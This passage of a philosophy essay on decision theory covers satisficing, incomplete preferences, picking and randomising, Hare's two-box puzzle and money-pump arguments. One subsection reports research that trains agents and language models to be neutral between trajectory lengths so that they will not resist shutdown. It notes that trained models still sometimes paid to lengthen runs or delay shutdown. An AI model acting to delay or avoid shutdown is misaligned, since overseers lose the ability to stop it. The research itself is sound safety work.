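A maximiser can also choose Split if she cares only about meeting the standard. Her utility is then 1 if her total meets the requirement when the lease ends, and 0 otherwise. Soon succeeds only if the lease ends after one year, which has probability 1 − q, and Late succeeds only if it lasts two years, which has probability q. Split succeeds either way, so it has the greatest expected utility unless she is certain how long the lease will last. Satisficing differs from maximising only if she would value a larger harvest but still considers Split acceptable.

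### Searching with limited time and knowledge

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon gave the example of someone selling a house who sets an acceptable price each day. If an offer reaches that price, the owner sells. Otherwise the owner keeps the house and sets a price for the next day. The owner cannot choose the best offer because the later ones have not arrived.

Critics reply that satisficing is just maximising with the costs of search included. Suppose the gardener is looking for a plot, each viewing costs her 2, and plots are equally likely to have any value from 0 to 100. If she has found a plot worth v, one more viewing would improve on it by (100 − v)²/200 on average. This equals the cost of a viewing when v is 80, so she should accept the first plot worth at least 80. She would look like a satisficer, even though she calculated her standard by maximising expected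 value.

That describes her search fairly well if she knows the costs and the range of plots. If she doesn't, she has to decide how much effort to put into finding out, and then how much effort to put into that decision. Eventually she has to use a standard she hasn't calculated. It doesn't have to be very accurate. In this example, the best standard gives her 80 on average after costs, and a standard of 70 gives her about 78.

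Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that agents in complicated environments cannot aim for the best plan, because one can nearly always find a better competing plan by adding unrelated errands. He describes an office robot that has to deliver one copy of a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivery to the first office is worth 10, delivery to the second is worth 9, and recharging the robot's battery afterward is worth another 3. Delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 12, which beats only delivering to the first. But delivering to the first office and then recharging is worth 13.

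In principle, the robot could compare plans for its whole working life, since nobody could add anything to those. If its life and its number of possible actions are limited, one of these plans will be at least as good as all the others. But Pollock points out that finding the best plan is intractable in the real world. He would have the agent adopt good plans and revise them when it finds better ones.

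These are good reasons to stop searching, but they do not justify taking the worse of two options that a person has already compared. If the gardener has found two plots, one worth 80 and one worth 90, and can rent either at no further cost, the difficulty of searching gives her no reason to take the plot worth 80.

### Turning down a better option

Slote thinks a person may choose a good enough option even when a better one is available. One of his examples is a person who has had a good lunch and turns down a free snack. The person knows he would enjoy it and that it would do him no harm, but he feels fine as he is. Slote considers this reasonable, and thinks morality can likewise permit an act that is not the best available.

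Slote's moral view is a form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Chappell's *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* contrasts it with maximising views, which require the best outcome one can bring about, and with scalar views, which only rank acts as better or worse. On a scalar view, one could call Split worse than Late without saying that the gardener must not choose it. Chappell argues that the main insights of all three views are compatible.

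Common sense seems to support Slote's moral claim. The reference article *Satisficing* points out that giving half of one's income to charity seems much better than giving 5%, but that most people don't think morality requires it. Many people think morality doesn't require it because the sacrifice is so large. When the gardener chooses between crops for herself, her utilities already include any sacrifice she makes, so the charity example gives her less support.

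The philosopher Philip Pettit objected to Slote that someone who believes one option is better, and sees nothing in favour of the other, has no reason to take the other. Many apparent counterexamples include such a reason. The person who turns down the snack may value moderation, for example, and someone who keeps an adequate pair of shoes may be tired of shopping. These people give up one good for the sake of another, which a maximiser can do too. A true test of Slote's claim would be a gardener who chose a sure 3 over a sure 4 when both figures included everything she cared about. It is hard to see what reason she could give.

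A defender could answer that a reason to take the 4 need not be a requirement to take it. This reply is coherent, but it allows more than most satisficers want. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Ben Bradley (2006; a different Bradley from the critic of Levi's rule) argues that every version of satisficing he examines permits people to prevent a better outcome in order to bring about a worse one. For example, suppose a neighbour is about to water Split as a favour, which would raise its totals to 2 and 5. The gardener locks the gate to keep him out, so her totals stay at 1 and 4. She has still met her standard, so satisficing seems to permit this.

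Some satisficers say that people may fall short of the best outcome only to avoid a personal sacrifice. Ben Bradley argues that this restriction also fails. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) offers a qualified defence of a version designed to accommodate the intuitions behind these objections. Another approach limits how much effort morality can demand but requires people to do as much good as they can with the effort they actually make. Locking the gate would then be wrong, because the gardener could have had a better harvest with less effort.

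### Wine that improves forever

Satisficing is most plausible when no option is best. In 1983 Pollock asked when one should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes the puzzle, in which the wine keeps improving forever instead of eventually going bad like most fine wine.

Suppose the owner is immortal, never gets impatient, and would get a utility of n from drinking the wine on day n. Whichever day she considers, the next day would be better. But if she always waits, she never drinks the wine and gets nothing, which is worse than drinking it on any day. She has to choose a day that she knows is not the best.

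This gives her an answer to Pettit. Whatever date she chooses, a later one would have been better, so that alone can't make her choice irrational unless every choice is. Someone could accept that every choice here is irrational, but then a theory of rational choice wouldn't help her, even though some choices are plainly much worse than others. Satisficing lets her recognize that opening the bottle on day 1,000 makes more sense than never opening it.

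But it doesn't determine which date she should choose. A standard of 100 would be no less arbitrary than one of 1,000 and would leave her with a tenth of the utility. The example also doesn't support settling for less when a best option exists, so it doesn't justify the gardener's choice of the sure 3.

An upper limit on utility, one of the replies to the St Petersburg game, would not solve the problem here. If the wine is worth 100 − 100/n on day n, its value never reaches 100 and every date is still worse than the next. But the limit makes it easier to settle for a date, because after day 100 she cannot gain more than 1 by waiting.

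The problem can also arise for a series of people, none of whom lives forever. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version in which each agent can either produce some value and end the process or leave the choice to the next agent. For example, the bottle could pass from parent to child, and every generation would have a good reason to leave it for the next.

### One more day in Hell

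*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses a related case about a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He would then return to Purgatory forever. A day in Heaven is as pleasant as a day in Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, before the man has been to Heaven, God offers him two more days there if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts again, and does the same every evening, so he spends eternity in Hell.

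If he stopped after ten deals, he would have ten days in Hell and then twenty in Heaven, which is much better than Purgatory alone. He could set a standard of ten more days in Heaven than in Hell and stop when he reached it. But on the tenth evening he would still have the same reason to accept another deal as he had on the first.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the suggestion that each of his choices is rational and only the pattern is irrational. They argue that people make decisions one at a time, and that a rule about the whole pattern would not lead anyone to choose differently on a given evening. They are also reluctant to rule out infinite cases or unbounded utilities to avoid such puzzles. In their view, ordinary decision theory can handle these cases, and perfectly rational people can sometimes avoid a sure loss by binding themselves in advance.

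Binding himself would get the man out of Hell, but he would still need a number of deals at which to stop. Ten is better than nine and eleven is better than ten, so he cannot choose the best number. He has the same problem as the owner of the wine, except that he can now settle it once. (Whether people who cannot bind themselves should keep to such a plan is a question for the section on sequences of choices.)

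### A daily risk of death

Now suppose the wine's owner has a 1% risk of dying each day, including the first. If she plans to open the bottle on day n, her chance of living to drink it is 0.99ⁿ, so the plan's expected utility is n × 0.99ⁿ.

| Planned day | Chance of being alive | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 30.3 |
| 99 | 0.370 | 36.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 36.6 |
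| 200 | 0.134 | 26.8 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 3.3 |

Delaying the plan from day n to day n + 1 multiplies its expected utility by 0.99(n + 1)/n. This factor is above 1 when n is less than 99, equal to 1 when n is 99, and below 1 when n is greater, so days 99 and 100 are equally good and better than all others. Even a small risk of death gives the owner a best date, so she no longer has to settle for a date she knows is worse than another. If the daily risk were 0.1%, the best dates would be days 999 and 1,000.

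She could still satisfice by choosing any day from 61 to 152, since each has at least 90% of the greatest expected utility. That would be reasonable if working out the best day were a nuisance. But this is Simon's reason for stopping, and a maximiser can accept it too.

Even for someone who will eventually die, there may be no best date. If the wine doubled in value every day, she would again have a reason to wait forever, as with the earlier reward that grew by 10% a year.

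She may also have no best date if she is unsure of the daily risk of dying. Suppose her beliefs about that risk follow the distribution in Sozou's account of hyperbolic discounting, with a mean of 1%. Her chance of being alive on day n is then 1/(1 + 0.01n), and opening the wine that day has an expected utility of n/(1 + 0.01n). This is 50 for day 100 and 90 for day 900, and it keeps rising towards 100 without reaching it. Although she is certain to die eventually, every date is worse than a later one. A standard of 90 is quite easy to defend, since no other plan could add as much as 10, but waiting until day 900 to meet it would leave her only a one in ten chance of tasting the wine.

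### The charitable trust

Arntzenius and colleagues cite a case from Landesman (1995) as a realistic variant of these puzzles. The trustees of a charitable fund can spend it now to relieve suffering, or invest it and relieve more later. If the fund always grows faster than prices, and more money always does more good, a later date for spending it is always better, but the fund helps nobody if the trustees never spend it.

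The risk of losing the money helps less with this problem than the risk of death does with the wine, because investments can keep growing at the same percentage rate. Suppose the fund grows by 4% a year after inflation and has a 1% chance each year of disappearing through fraud or confiscation. Its expected value then rises by about 3% a year, however long the trustees wait. If the yearly risk were 5%, the expected value would fall, and the trustees should spend the money at once. In neither case is there a best future date to spend it.

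Diminishing returns don't necessarily give the trustees a best date to spend the fund either. If the good they can do rises with the square root of the sum they spend, the expected good still grows by about 1% a year. They would have a best date if the good levelled off as the sum grew, because its annual growth rate would eventually fall below the annual risk of losing the fund. Waiting could also stop being worthwhile if the problems became more expensive to solve.

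Without some such limit, the trustees have to settle for an amount of good that they could exceed by waiting. The purpose of the trust may suggest a standard. If they want to build a hospital, for instance, they can wait until they have enough money to build and run it. They could also require a plan to do enough for each of several causes, without deciding how much relief of hunger is worth how much medical research. (They might instead spend the income each year and keep the capital, but comparing endless streams raises difficulties that a later section takes up.)

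### Applying the standard only to non-dominated options

The gardener who locked out her neighbour could not have done so if she had applied her standard only to non-dominated options, because Split with water, which has totals of 2 and 5, dominates Split without it. She can remove dominated options before or after she applies the standard and get the same result, because any option that dominates one that meets the standard also meets it. For the same reason, if a finite menu has an acceptable option, it still has one after she removes the dominated options.

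The restriction also avoids the cycle among Leave, Block and Cash. When all three are available, an artificial agent that requires a total of at least 1 at each horizon accepts Leave and Cash but rejects Block, whose total at horizon 1 is 0. It also rejects Block when only one of the others is available. More generally, if the standard stays the same, adding an option cannot make a rejected option acceptable.

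Pettit's objection is harder to settle. When the gardener chooses a non-dominated option, any rival either has the same totals or does worse at some horizon, so she always has a reason if she takes less. Split, for example, leaves her better off than Late if the lease ends after one year.

But the reason may be very poor. Suppose fruit bushes have seeded themselves on the gardener's plot. If she leaves them alone, her totals will be 3 after one year and a million after two. If she digs them up and sows a little more of her quick crop, her totals will be 3.01 and 4. Neither option dominates, and both meet a standard of 1 and 4, so she may destroy the bushes for an extra 0.01 in the first year. This is very close to the behaviour that Ben Bradley objects to.

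If the gardener puts q at 0.9 and measures her prospects by expected totals, Late is worth 9 to her and Split is worth 3.7. Those figures already account for the chance that the lease ends early, so she can't count that chance again as a reason to choose Split. If she chose Split, she would knowingly be taking less, just as if she took a sure 3 over a sure 4.

The objection no longer applies if she has no value for q, or if she prefers one option to another only when it dominates, because she then doesn't think Late is better than Split. She is using satisficing to choose between options she cannot rank, and she doesn't need Slote's claim to defend it. The restriction therefore answers the objection only for someone with a preferential gap between the options. The objection still applies to someone who has ranked them and passes over the better one.

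The gardener still has to defend the standard itself, because she could select any non-dominated option by using that option's totals as the standard. A standard of 3 and 3 selects Soon, 0 and 10 selects Late, and 1 and 4 selects Split. This works for every non-dominated option, because a rival that met the standard would have at least as great a total at every horizon, and would therefore either dominate the option or match it. If she sets her standard after looking at the options, she can justify whichever one she already wanted.

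Her two bills give her a reason to set the standard at 1 and 4, whatever options are available. Without bills or something else that made a particular amount matter, she could only choose a number that felt about right. She could also set a lower standard, such as 1 and 3, but that would leave both Soon and Split, and she would need another way to choose between them.

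## Leaving the choice open by picking or randomising

When neither dominance nor a standard decides between Soon and Late, the gardener can look for another rule or just take either. Some philosophers and economists think she needs no further rule and may take any option that is not worse than another.

### What Maximality permits

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between optimal and maximal options. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is preferred to it. For someone with complete preferences, these are the same options. But suppose a gardener prefers one option to another only when it dominates, and she has to choose between Soon, Late and the improved Late (with totals of 0 and 11). None of them is optimal, because she cannot rank Soon against either version of Late. Only Soon and the improved Late are maximal, so Maximality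 permits either of them and rules out the original Late.

Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished making up their minds. If the gardener sows nothing, her totals are 0 and 0, which every one of her crops dominates. Waiting for a complete ranking could therefore leave her with the one result she knows is worse than the others.

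How much Maximality permits depends on how many preferences she has. Suppose she prefers one option to another when its expected total is greater at every value of q she takes seriously. If she takes every value from 0 to 1 seriously, she may choose Soon, Late or Split. If her range is 0.2 to 0.6, she prefers Soon to Split, which is then worth at most 2.8, and may choose Soon or Late. If her range is 0.4 to 0.8, she must choose Late.

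Manski thinks any choice that respects dominance is rational. He applies this to a farmer who knows the likely yields of corn and soy but not their prices. Depending on the price and the harvest, corn could earn from −1 to 3 and soy from 0 to 2. Soy is better than leaving the land empty, but neither crop stochastically dominates the other at every possible price, so Manski thinks the farmer could rationally plant either. In his view, an adviser may explain which crop the farmer would plant under various criteria, but should not tell him which criterion to use. The farmer is left to choose between criteria as well as crops, and Manski deliberately offers no advice on either choice.

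### Picking, choosing and committing

In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser asked how people act when they have no preference. In the definition Cass Sunstein quotes from their paper, people choose when their preferences determine which option they take, and pick when they have to take one but their preferences don't determine which.

Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of someone who may take one candy from a bowl of identical candies. They would rather have one than none, so they have a reason to pick a candy but no reason to pick any particular one.

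Unlike the choice between the candies, the choice between Soon and Late makes a difference. If picking were reasonable only between exactly equal options, the gardener could not appeal to it. *The Concept of Picking* offers a broader account, in which picking occurs whenever reasons do not single out one option and the agent falls back on a process unrelated to reasons. On this account, the gardener could plant the bushes just because they were closer.

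The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the will a larger role than simply picking does, which may seem too casual for a choice that matters. He argued that reasons often make several options eligible without ranking them, and a person can then take the one she wants. Her wanting it need not be a further reason that makes it better than the others.

The philosopher Ruth Chang goes further. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) explains her interest in "hard choices", in which someone prefers each option in some respects and has no settled way of trading those respects off. Her best-known example is choosing between becoming a philosopher and a lawyer. Chang thinks that when other reasons don't settle the choice, a person can give herself a reason to take one option by committing herself to it. The gardener could commit herself to being someone who plants for future years, and would then have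 a reason to choose Late.

If she has a reason to commit to Late, her reasons had not run out, and if she has none, she seems merely to have picked a commitment, as she could have picked a crop. A defender of Chang could accept that nothing guides the commitment and still insist that committing differs from letting a coin decide, because it is something she does and can stand behind afterwards.

### Whether to toss a coin

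Maximality lets an agent pick any maximal option without randomising. A gardener who always takes the first crop in the seed catalogue satisfies it as long as that crop is maximal.

If she knows q, she has no reason to prefer tossing a coin. The expected total of a fair toss between Soon and Late is 1.5 + 5q, halfway between 3 and 10q, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

Randomising can be useful if she has only a range for q. Suppose again that the range is 0.2 to 0.6.

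| What she does | Most she could lose in expectation | Value of q at which she loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Soon | 3 | 0.6 |
| Takes Late | 1 | 0.2 |
| Gives each an even chance | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Takes Late with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2 or 0.6 |

If she wants to keep this possible loss small, which Manski considers a reasonable aim, she should randomise with odds of three to one. But she is then following a further rule, and no longer leaving the choice open. The protection also lasts only until she randomises. After that she has either Soon or Late, and could lose as much as if she had simply picked that option.

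A general duty to randomise would sometimes make things worse. Bradley points out that another option can dominate a mixture of two undominated ones. Suppose the gardener finds a better compromise than Split, with totals of 2 and 7, which neither dominates Soon or Late nor is dominated by them. At both horizons, this compromise is better than a fair toss between Soon and Late, which has expected totals of 1.5 and 6.5. It is also better at both than giving all three crops an equal chance, which has expected totals of about 1.67 and 6.67.

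### Whether the coin rules out Split

The fair toss between Soon and Late also beats the original Split on average at both horizons. An obvious objection is that the gardener gets only one of the crops, not the average, and Split beats each crop at one of the horizons.

| Coin and horizon | Total from the toss | Total from Split |
|---|---|---|
| Soon, one year | 3 | 1 |
| Soon, two years | 3 | 4 |
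| Late, one year | 0 | 1 |
| Late, two years | 10 | 4 |

This is a good reply if the totals are amounts of fruit, because someone who needs at least 1 whatever happens has a reason to avoid the toss. It is much weaker if the totals are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, which already reflect her attitude to risk. She would then prefer the toss under either lease. Given a one-year lease, she would rather have an even chance of 3 or 0 than a sure 1, and given a two-year lease, she would rather have an even chance of 3 or 10 than a sure 4.

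She could also reason from the result of the toss. Whether the coin gives her Soon or Late, she has no preference between that result and Split. This seems to show that she is permitted to choose Split, but reasoning from the horizon seems to show that she is not.

I think the argument from the horizon is better here. Her gap between Soon and Split exists only because she does not know how long the lease will last, and fixing the horizon closes it.

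 The argument from the coin stops too early, at a point where she is still missing information that would settle the comparison.

### Take the Sugar

Some preferential gaps would remain even with all the information. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, asks how to choose between gambles whose prizes have such a gap between them. Suppose someone has a preferential gap between prizes A and B that adding a dollar to either would not close. A coin toss decides which prize goes into which of two opaque boxes. She then sees a dollar go into the right-hand box.

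| Where the prizes are | Right-hand box | Left-hand box |
|---|---|---|
| A is on the right | A and a dollar | B |
| B is on the right | B and a dollar | A |

The case for requiring her to take the right-hand box is that both boxes give her an even chance of each prize, but only that one includes a dollar. If there were a single box, equally likely to contain A or B, and she could take it with or without the dollar, she would obviously have to take the dollar. Her chances of each outcome are the same in that game as in this one.

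On the other hand, she knows that if she looked inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, whatever she saw. It would be odd if she were allowed to take either box when she knows what is in them but had to take a particular one when she doesn't.

Hare describes a theory for each answer. Under prospectism, which he favours, an option is permissible only if it has the greatest expected utility on some consistent way of filling in the gaps in her preferences. However she fills them in, adding a dollar to either A or B makes it better, so the right-hand box always has the greatest expected utility. Under deferentialism, she may defer to her better-informed self and take either box.

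Bales and colleagues reject prospectism because it conflicts with a principle they call Competitiveness. Under this principle, an option is permissible if, in every possible state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The left-hand box meets this condition. They argue that she has to take the dollar in the one-box game because she gets the same prize either way, whereas in the two-box game taking the dollar also changes the prize.

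They support this by changing the odds. Suppose a die decides where the prizes go, and A goes into the right-hand box only if it lands on six. Prospectism now permits her to take the left-hand box, because some ways of filling in her preferences make A much better than B. But in the one-box game she must still take the dollar, whatever the odds. If the one-box game were the reason to take the dollar from the right-hand box, it would be surprising if that reason applied only when a fair coin placed the prizes.

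They also doubt that one can treat the dollar as a separate reason. In another case, a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and adds a dollar to the right-hand box. If the coin lands heads, the casual voucher goes on the left and both boxes also contain a suit. Each box has the same chance of containing each voucher and the suit, so the dollar looks like the only difference. But only the left-hand box can contain both the casual voucher and a suit, which the chooser wants far more than any other combination.

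This is a good objection to counting up the contents one by one. It doesn't remove the case for taking the extra dollar in Hare's original game, where each complete outcome on the left has an equally likely counterpart on the right that is better by a dollar. Anyone who extends Manski's requirement of stochastic dominance to such prizes has to take the right-hand box, but can still hold that either box may be picked when the prizes are visible. *Hard Choices Made Harder* uses the puzzle to show that no decision theory for people with such preferences satisfies every condition on a short list of individually plausible ones, so any answer has to give up at least one of them.

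Taking the dollar is easier to defend in the gardener's case. If the boxes held Soon and Late, and the right-hand box added 0.1 to the first year's harvest, its expected totals over the two horizons would be 1.6 and 6.6, compared with 1.5 and 6.5 for the left-hand box. Whichever horizon she uses, the bonus is the only difference between the boxes' expected totals.

### Evidence that people have preferential gaps

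In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) used an online experiment with over 1,300 participants to test whether people have incomplete preferences. Participants compared lotteries that depended on a dictionary's word of the day. One lottery paid $2 if the word three days later was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could say that they preferred one lottery, were indifferent, or did not know how to rank the two.

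Paying people for such answers is difficult because if the experimenters drew one of the two lotteries at random whenever someone declined to rank a pair, people who liked randomising might decline for that reason. Nielsen and Rigotti instead estimated each person's preferences from only the pairs she ranked, and paid her according to what the estimate predicted she would choose in a question she never saw.

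In the main sample, 39% of participants declined to rank at least one pair. Declined pairs made up about 3% of all comparisons, and about 7% of comparisons by participants who declined at least once. Participants took longest over these pairs.

The participants faced the same pairs again but could no longer decline to choose or report indifference. Their choices then violated transitivity far more often, and 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference they had stated when they were free to decline. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as a sign of hidden gaps in people's preferences, though they accept that mistakes or unstable tastes could explain some of them. The reversals were most common in pairs that other people had declined to rank, which supports their interpretation.

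In the same experiment, 43% of participants who were unsure of a verb's probability declined to rank at least one pair, but so did 36% of those who were sure. When the experimenters stated the probability, the share who declined was about the same as in the main sample. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps come mainly from unsettled attitudes to risk, and much less from uncertain beliefs. If that holds for the gardener, learning q might not settle her choice.

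This evidence is limited because the lotteries did not involve trading sooner rewards against later ones. Declining to rank two lotteries is also not quite enough to show a preferential gap, which requires that a person still decline after one of them improves.

Other experiments also suggest that some people have incomplete preferences. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), most participants who sometimes put off choosing fitted a model of incomplete but transitive preferences better than a model of utility maximisation. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half the participants behaved as one theory of incomplete preferences predicts.

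Ordinary indifference is common too. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports an experiment in which 138 people could choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. Utility maximisation described the choices of 100 people fairly well, and 83 of those people were indifferent between at least two options. An experimenter who sees someone hesitate therefore cannot assume that the person has a gap in their preferences.

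### Training agents to choose at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained artificial agents to randomise. They wanted agents that satisfy POST and so have no preference between different horizons. In practice, such agents choose each horizon some of the time, so the researchers needed to reward agents for varying the horizon they chose.

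The agents moved around small grids and collected coins of different values. In one grid, a run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 without the extra steps and 3 with them.

The reward function, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), applies to a series of runs in the same grid. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

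λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, N is the number of earlier runs of that length in the series, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The fraction c/m rewards the agent for doing well given the length of the run. Collecting the 2 in a short run counts as much as collecting the 3 in a long one, because each is the most the agent can collect in a run of that length. The other factor makes a length less rewarding the more often the agent has chosen it. For example, if λ is 0.9 and three of the first four runs were short, the factor for the fifth run is 0.9 if it is short and about 1.11 if it is long.

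The agent could earn the most by alternating between lengths, but it cannot tell the runs in a series apart, so it cannot know which length is due next. Thornley and colleagues prove that its best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and collect as much as possible given that length. Improving the coins in the longer run would not change this, because c and m would rise together. The lack of preference would therefore persist, as a preferential gap does.

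An agent's usefulness score was the expected share of the available coins it collected, given the length it chose. Its neutrality score was the entropy of its choice of length, which with two lengths is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Simple agents trained in nine grids learned to be both useful and neutral with few extra runs.

In the 2026 follow-up, Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks with two standard algorithms and tested them in grids the networks had not seen. The networks scored 0.74 for usefulness under both algorithms, 11% and 18% higher than conventionally trained networks. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality, so these networks were still some way from choosing evenly between lengths.

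Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem had four options, a good and a bad one with a short run and a good and a bad one with a long run. On 500 new problems of this kind, both models almost always avoided the bad options. In another 500 problems, the models could raise their chance of a long run by accepting a lower score at every length.

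| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Average probability of paying for a longer run | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The fall in the second and third rows is encouraging because the training included no problems about accepting a loss to change the odds. But Neutrality requires an agent never to accept such a loss, and the models still did so between a fifth and a third of the time. Llama also became less likely to delay shutdown when delaying would have improved its score at every length. Neutrality requires it to prefer delaying in that case.

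These results show that designers can train models to choose randomly between horizons, at least when the models are small and the tasks are simple. They are not evidence about whether a person with a gap between Soon and Late should toss a coin.

### Guidance when the stakes are high

Picking a candy is harmless, but picking can seem irresponsible when a great deal depends on the choice. Bales and colleagues describe someone who can save either her mother from a flood or her father from an avalanche, and who has no preference about which of them lives. She then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not of avalanche victims. She would rather have the counselling than not, but it gives her no adequate reason to save her father.

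Maximality permits her to save either parent, and it is hard to think of better advice. Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that if we always aim to maximise some value, a choice can be difficult only because the calculation is difficult. Her difficulty does not seem to be of that kind, and if a rule gave her a definite answer, that answer would not obviously reflect anything she had missed.

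The objection is stronger when the gap comes from failing to use what one knows. Bradley gives an example with a coin of unknown bias. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays a small sum whatever happens, say a penny, and a further £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The first bet is better for any probability of heads between 0.02 and 0.99, but it does not dominate, so Maximality permits the second. Bradley thinks a good rule would reject it.

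The gardener with self-seeded bushes is in a similar position if she prefers only dominating options, but she doesn't need a tie-breaker to save the bushes. If she is confident that q is at least one in a million, she prefers to keep them, and Maximality forbids her to dig them up.

Under maximality, she may also have to find out more before she picks. Suppose her range for q is 0.2 to 0.6 and the landlord will tell her, for a fee, how long the lease will last. She would then plant Soon if the lease is one year and Late if it is two, which gives an expected total of 3 + 7q before the fee. At every q in her range, this is at least 1.2 more than she can expect from the better of Soon and Late. If the fee is less than 1.2, she prefers paying it to planting either crop without asking, so she is not allowed to pick without asking.

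If the landlord doesn't know either, she is back to choosing between Soon and Late. She could get a definite answer by settling on a single value of q, but 0.25 would favour Soon and 0.35 would favour Late. Unless she has evidence for one value over the other, that answer would be no better founded than simply picking an option.

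## Whether the rules hold up over a sequence of choices

The gardener can't end up with a dominated option if she chooses between Soon and Late only once, but she can if she makes two choices in a row. Suppose her plot is planted with Late, with totals of 0 and 10. A neighbour offers to swap it for his plot of Soon, with totals of 3 and 3. He then offers to swap back but keep one unit of the second-year harvest, which would leave her with totals of 0 and 9. If she prefers one option to another only when it dominates, she has no preference for or against either swap, and Maximality permits both. If she accepts both, she ends up with 0 and 9, when she could have kept 0 and 10 by doing nothing.

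A series of trades like this is called a money pump. Views differ on whether a rule that is acceptable for one choice must also be safe over many. A gardener who maximises her expected total is safe from this series if she keeps to one value of q, the probability that the lease lasts into the second year. She makes the first swap only if q is at most 0.3 and the second only if q is at least a third, so she never makes both.

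In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls the series non-forcing because the gardener may accept both swaps but doesn't have to. He concedes that it is a poor way to make money. She might accept the first swap and refuse the second, in which case the neighbour has only traded Soon for Late. Still, some agents would accept both swaps fairly often. Thornley's agents, for example, choose at random when they lack a preference, and one that accepted each swap with an even chance would end up with the worsened Late a quarter of the time.

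### Gustafsson's case for complete preferences

Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free. He argues that if the gardener's beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of her two swaps must be irrational. It must be the first, because by the second the original Late is no longer available and she doesn't prefer Soon to the worsened Late. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person does later, so the first swap is irrational even if she refuses the second.

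This leads him to a principle of precaution, that one should not give up an option if the next choice will be between a worsened version of it and something one does not prefer to that worsened version. A gardener who follows this principle keeps her original Late and avoids the loss. But Gustafsson describes a longer series, illustrated next with the gardener's crops, in which the same caution leads her to a loss.

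| Offer | Totals if she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 9) | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | (0, 8) | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | (2, 2) | She keeps (0, 10) |

She starts with Late and knows all four offers in advance. Accepting any of them ends the series. She can work out what to do by reasoning backward from the last offer.

1. At offer 4, she has no preference between (2, 2) and (0, 10), so she might take either.
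2. At offer 3, refusing could leave her with (2, 2), which is worse than the (3, 3) on offer, and could not bring her anything she prefers to (3, 3). Precaution tells her to accept.
3. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between (0, 8) and (3, 3). She has no preference, so she might take either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could leave her with (0, 8), which is worse than (0, 9), and could not bring her anything she prefers to (0, 9). Precaution tells her to accept.

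She ends up with (0, 9), though she could have kept (0, 10) by refusing every offer. This time the series is forcing, since precaution requires her to accept the first offer. Gustafsson concludes that rationality requires complete preferences. He argues that a finite mind can meet this requirement even with infinitely many outcomes, because it only needs a way to rank two options when comparing them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

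A gardener who never looked ahead would refuse the first offer, because (0, 9) is worse than what she has. Oddly, one who looks ahead accepts it, because she treats her own later choice as a risk when she could just decide to keep Late at offer 4. Gustafsson considers someone who is certain she will follow a tie-breaker at that point. He replies that his argument does not depend on what she believes about her later choices. She escapes it only if departing from the tie-breaker would be irrational. He denies that it would be, because he accepts a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which the rationality of a choice depends only on what one can still reach from that point.

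Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that money-pump arguments in general, unlike theorems, depend on substantive assumptions, which may be false. He also distinguishes the claim that rational agents must satisfy an axiom from the claim that advanced artificial agents will satisfy it.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it at later choices. If the gardener plans to keep Late and refuses all four offers, she loses nothing.

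Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how resolute choice works and rejects them all. In the simplest, a person follows her plan even when she prefers to abandon it, which he considers irrational. In another, adopting the plan changes her preferences. Gustafsson replies that if she has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, the old ones look irrational. In a third, she cannot depart from the plan once she has adopted it, as Odysseus could not leave the mast. But binding oneself in this way is an extra option, and someone who doesn't have it still faces the original problem.

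On two other accounts, she cares about sticking to her plans or about not being exploited. Gustafsson asks why she should care about either at offer 4, when any loss she could have avoided earlier is a sunk cost.

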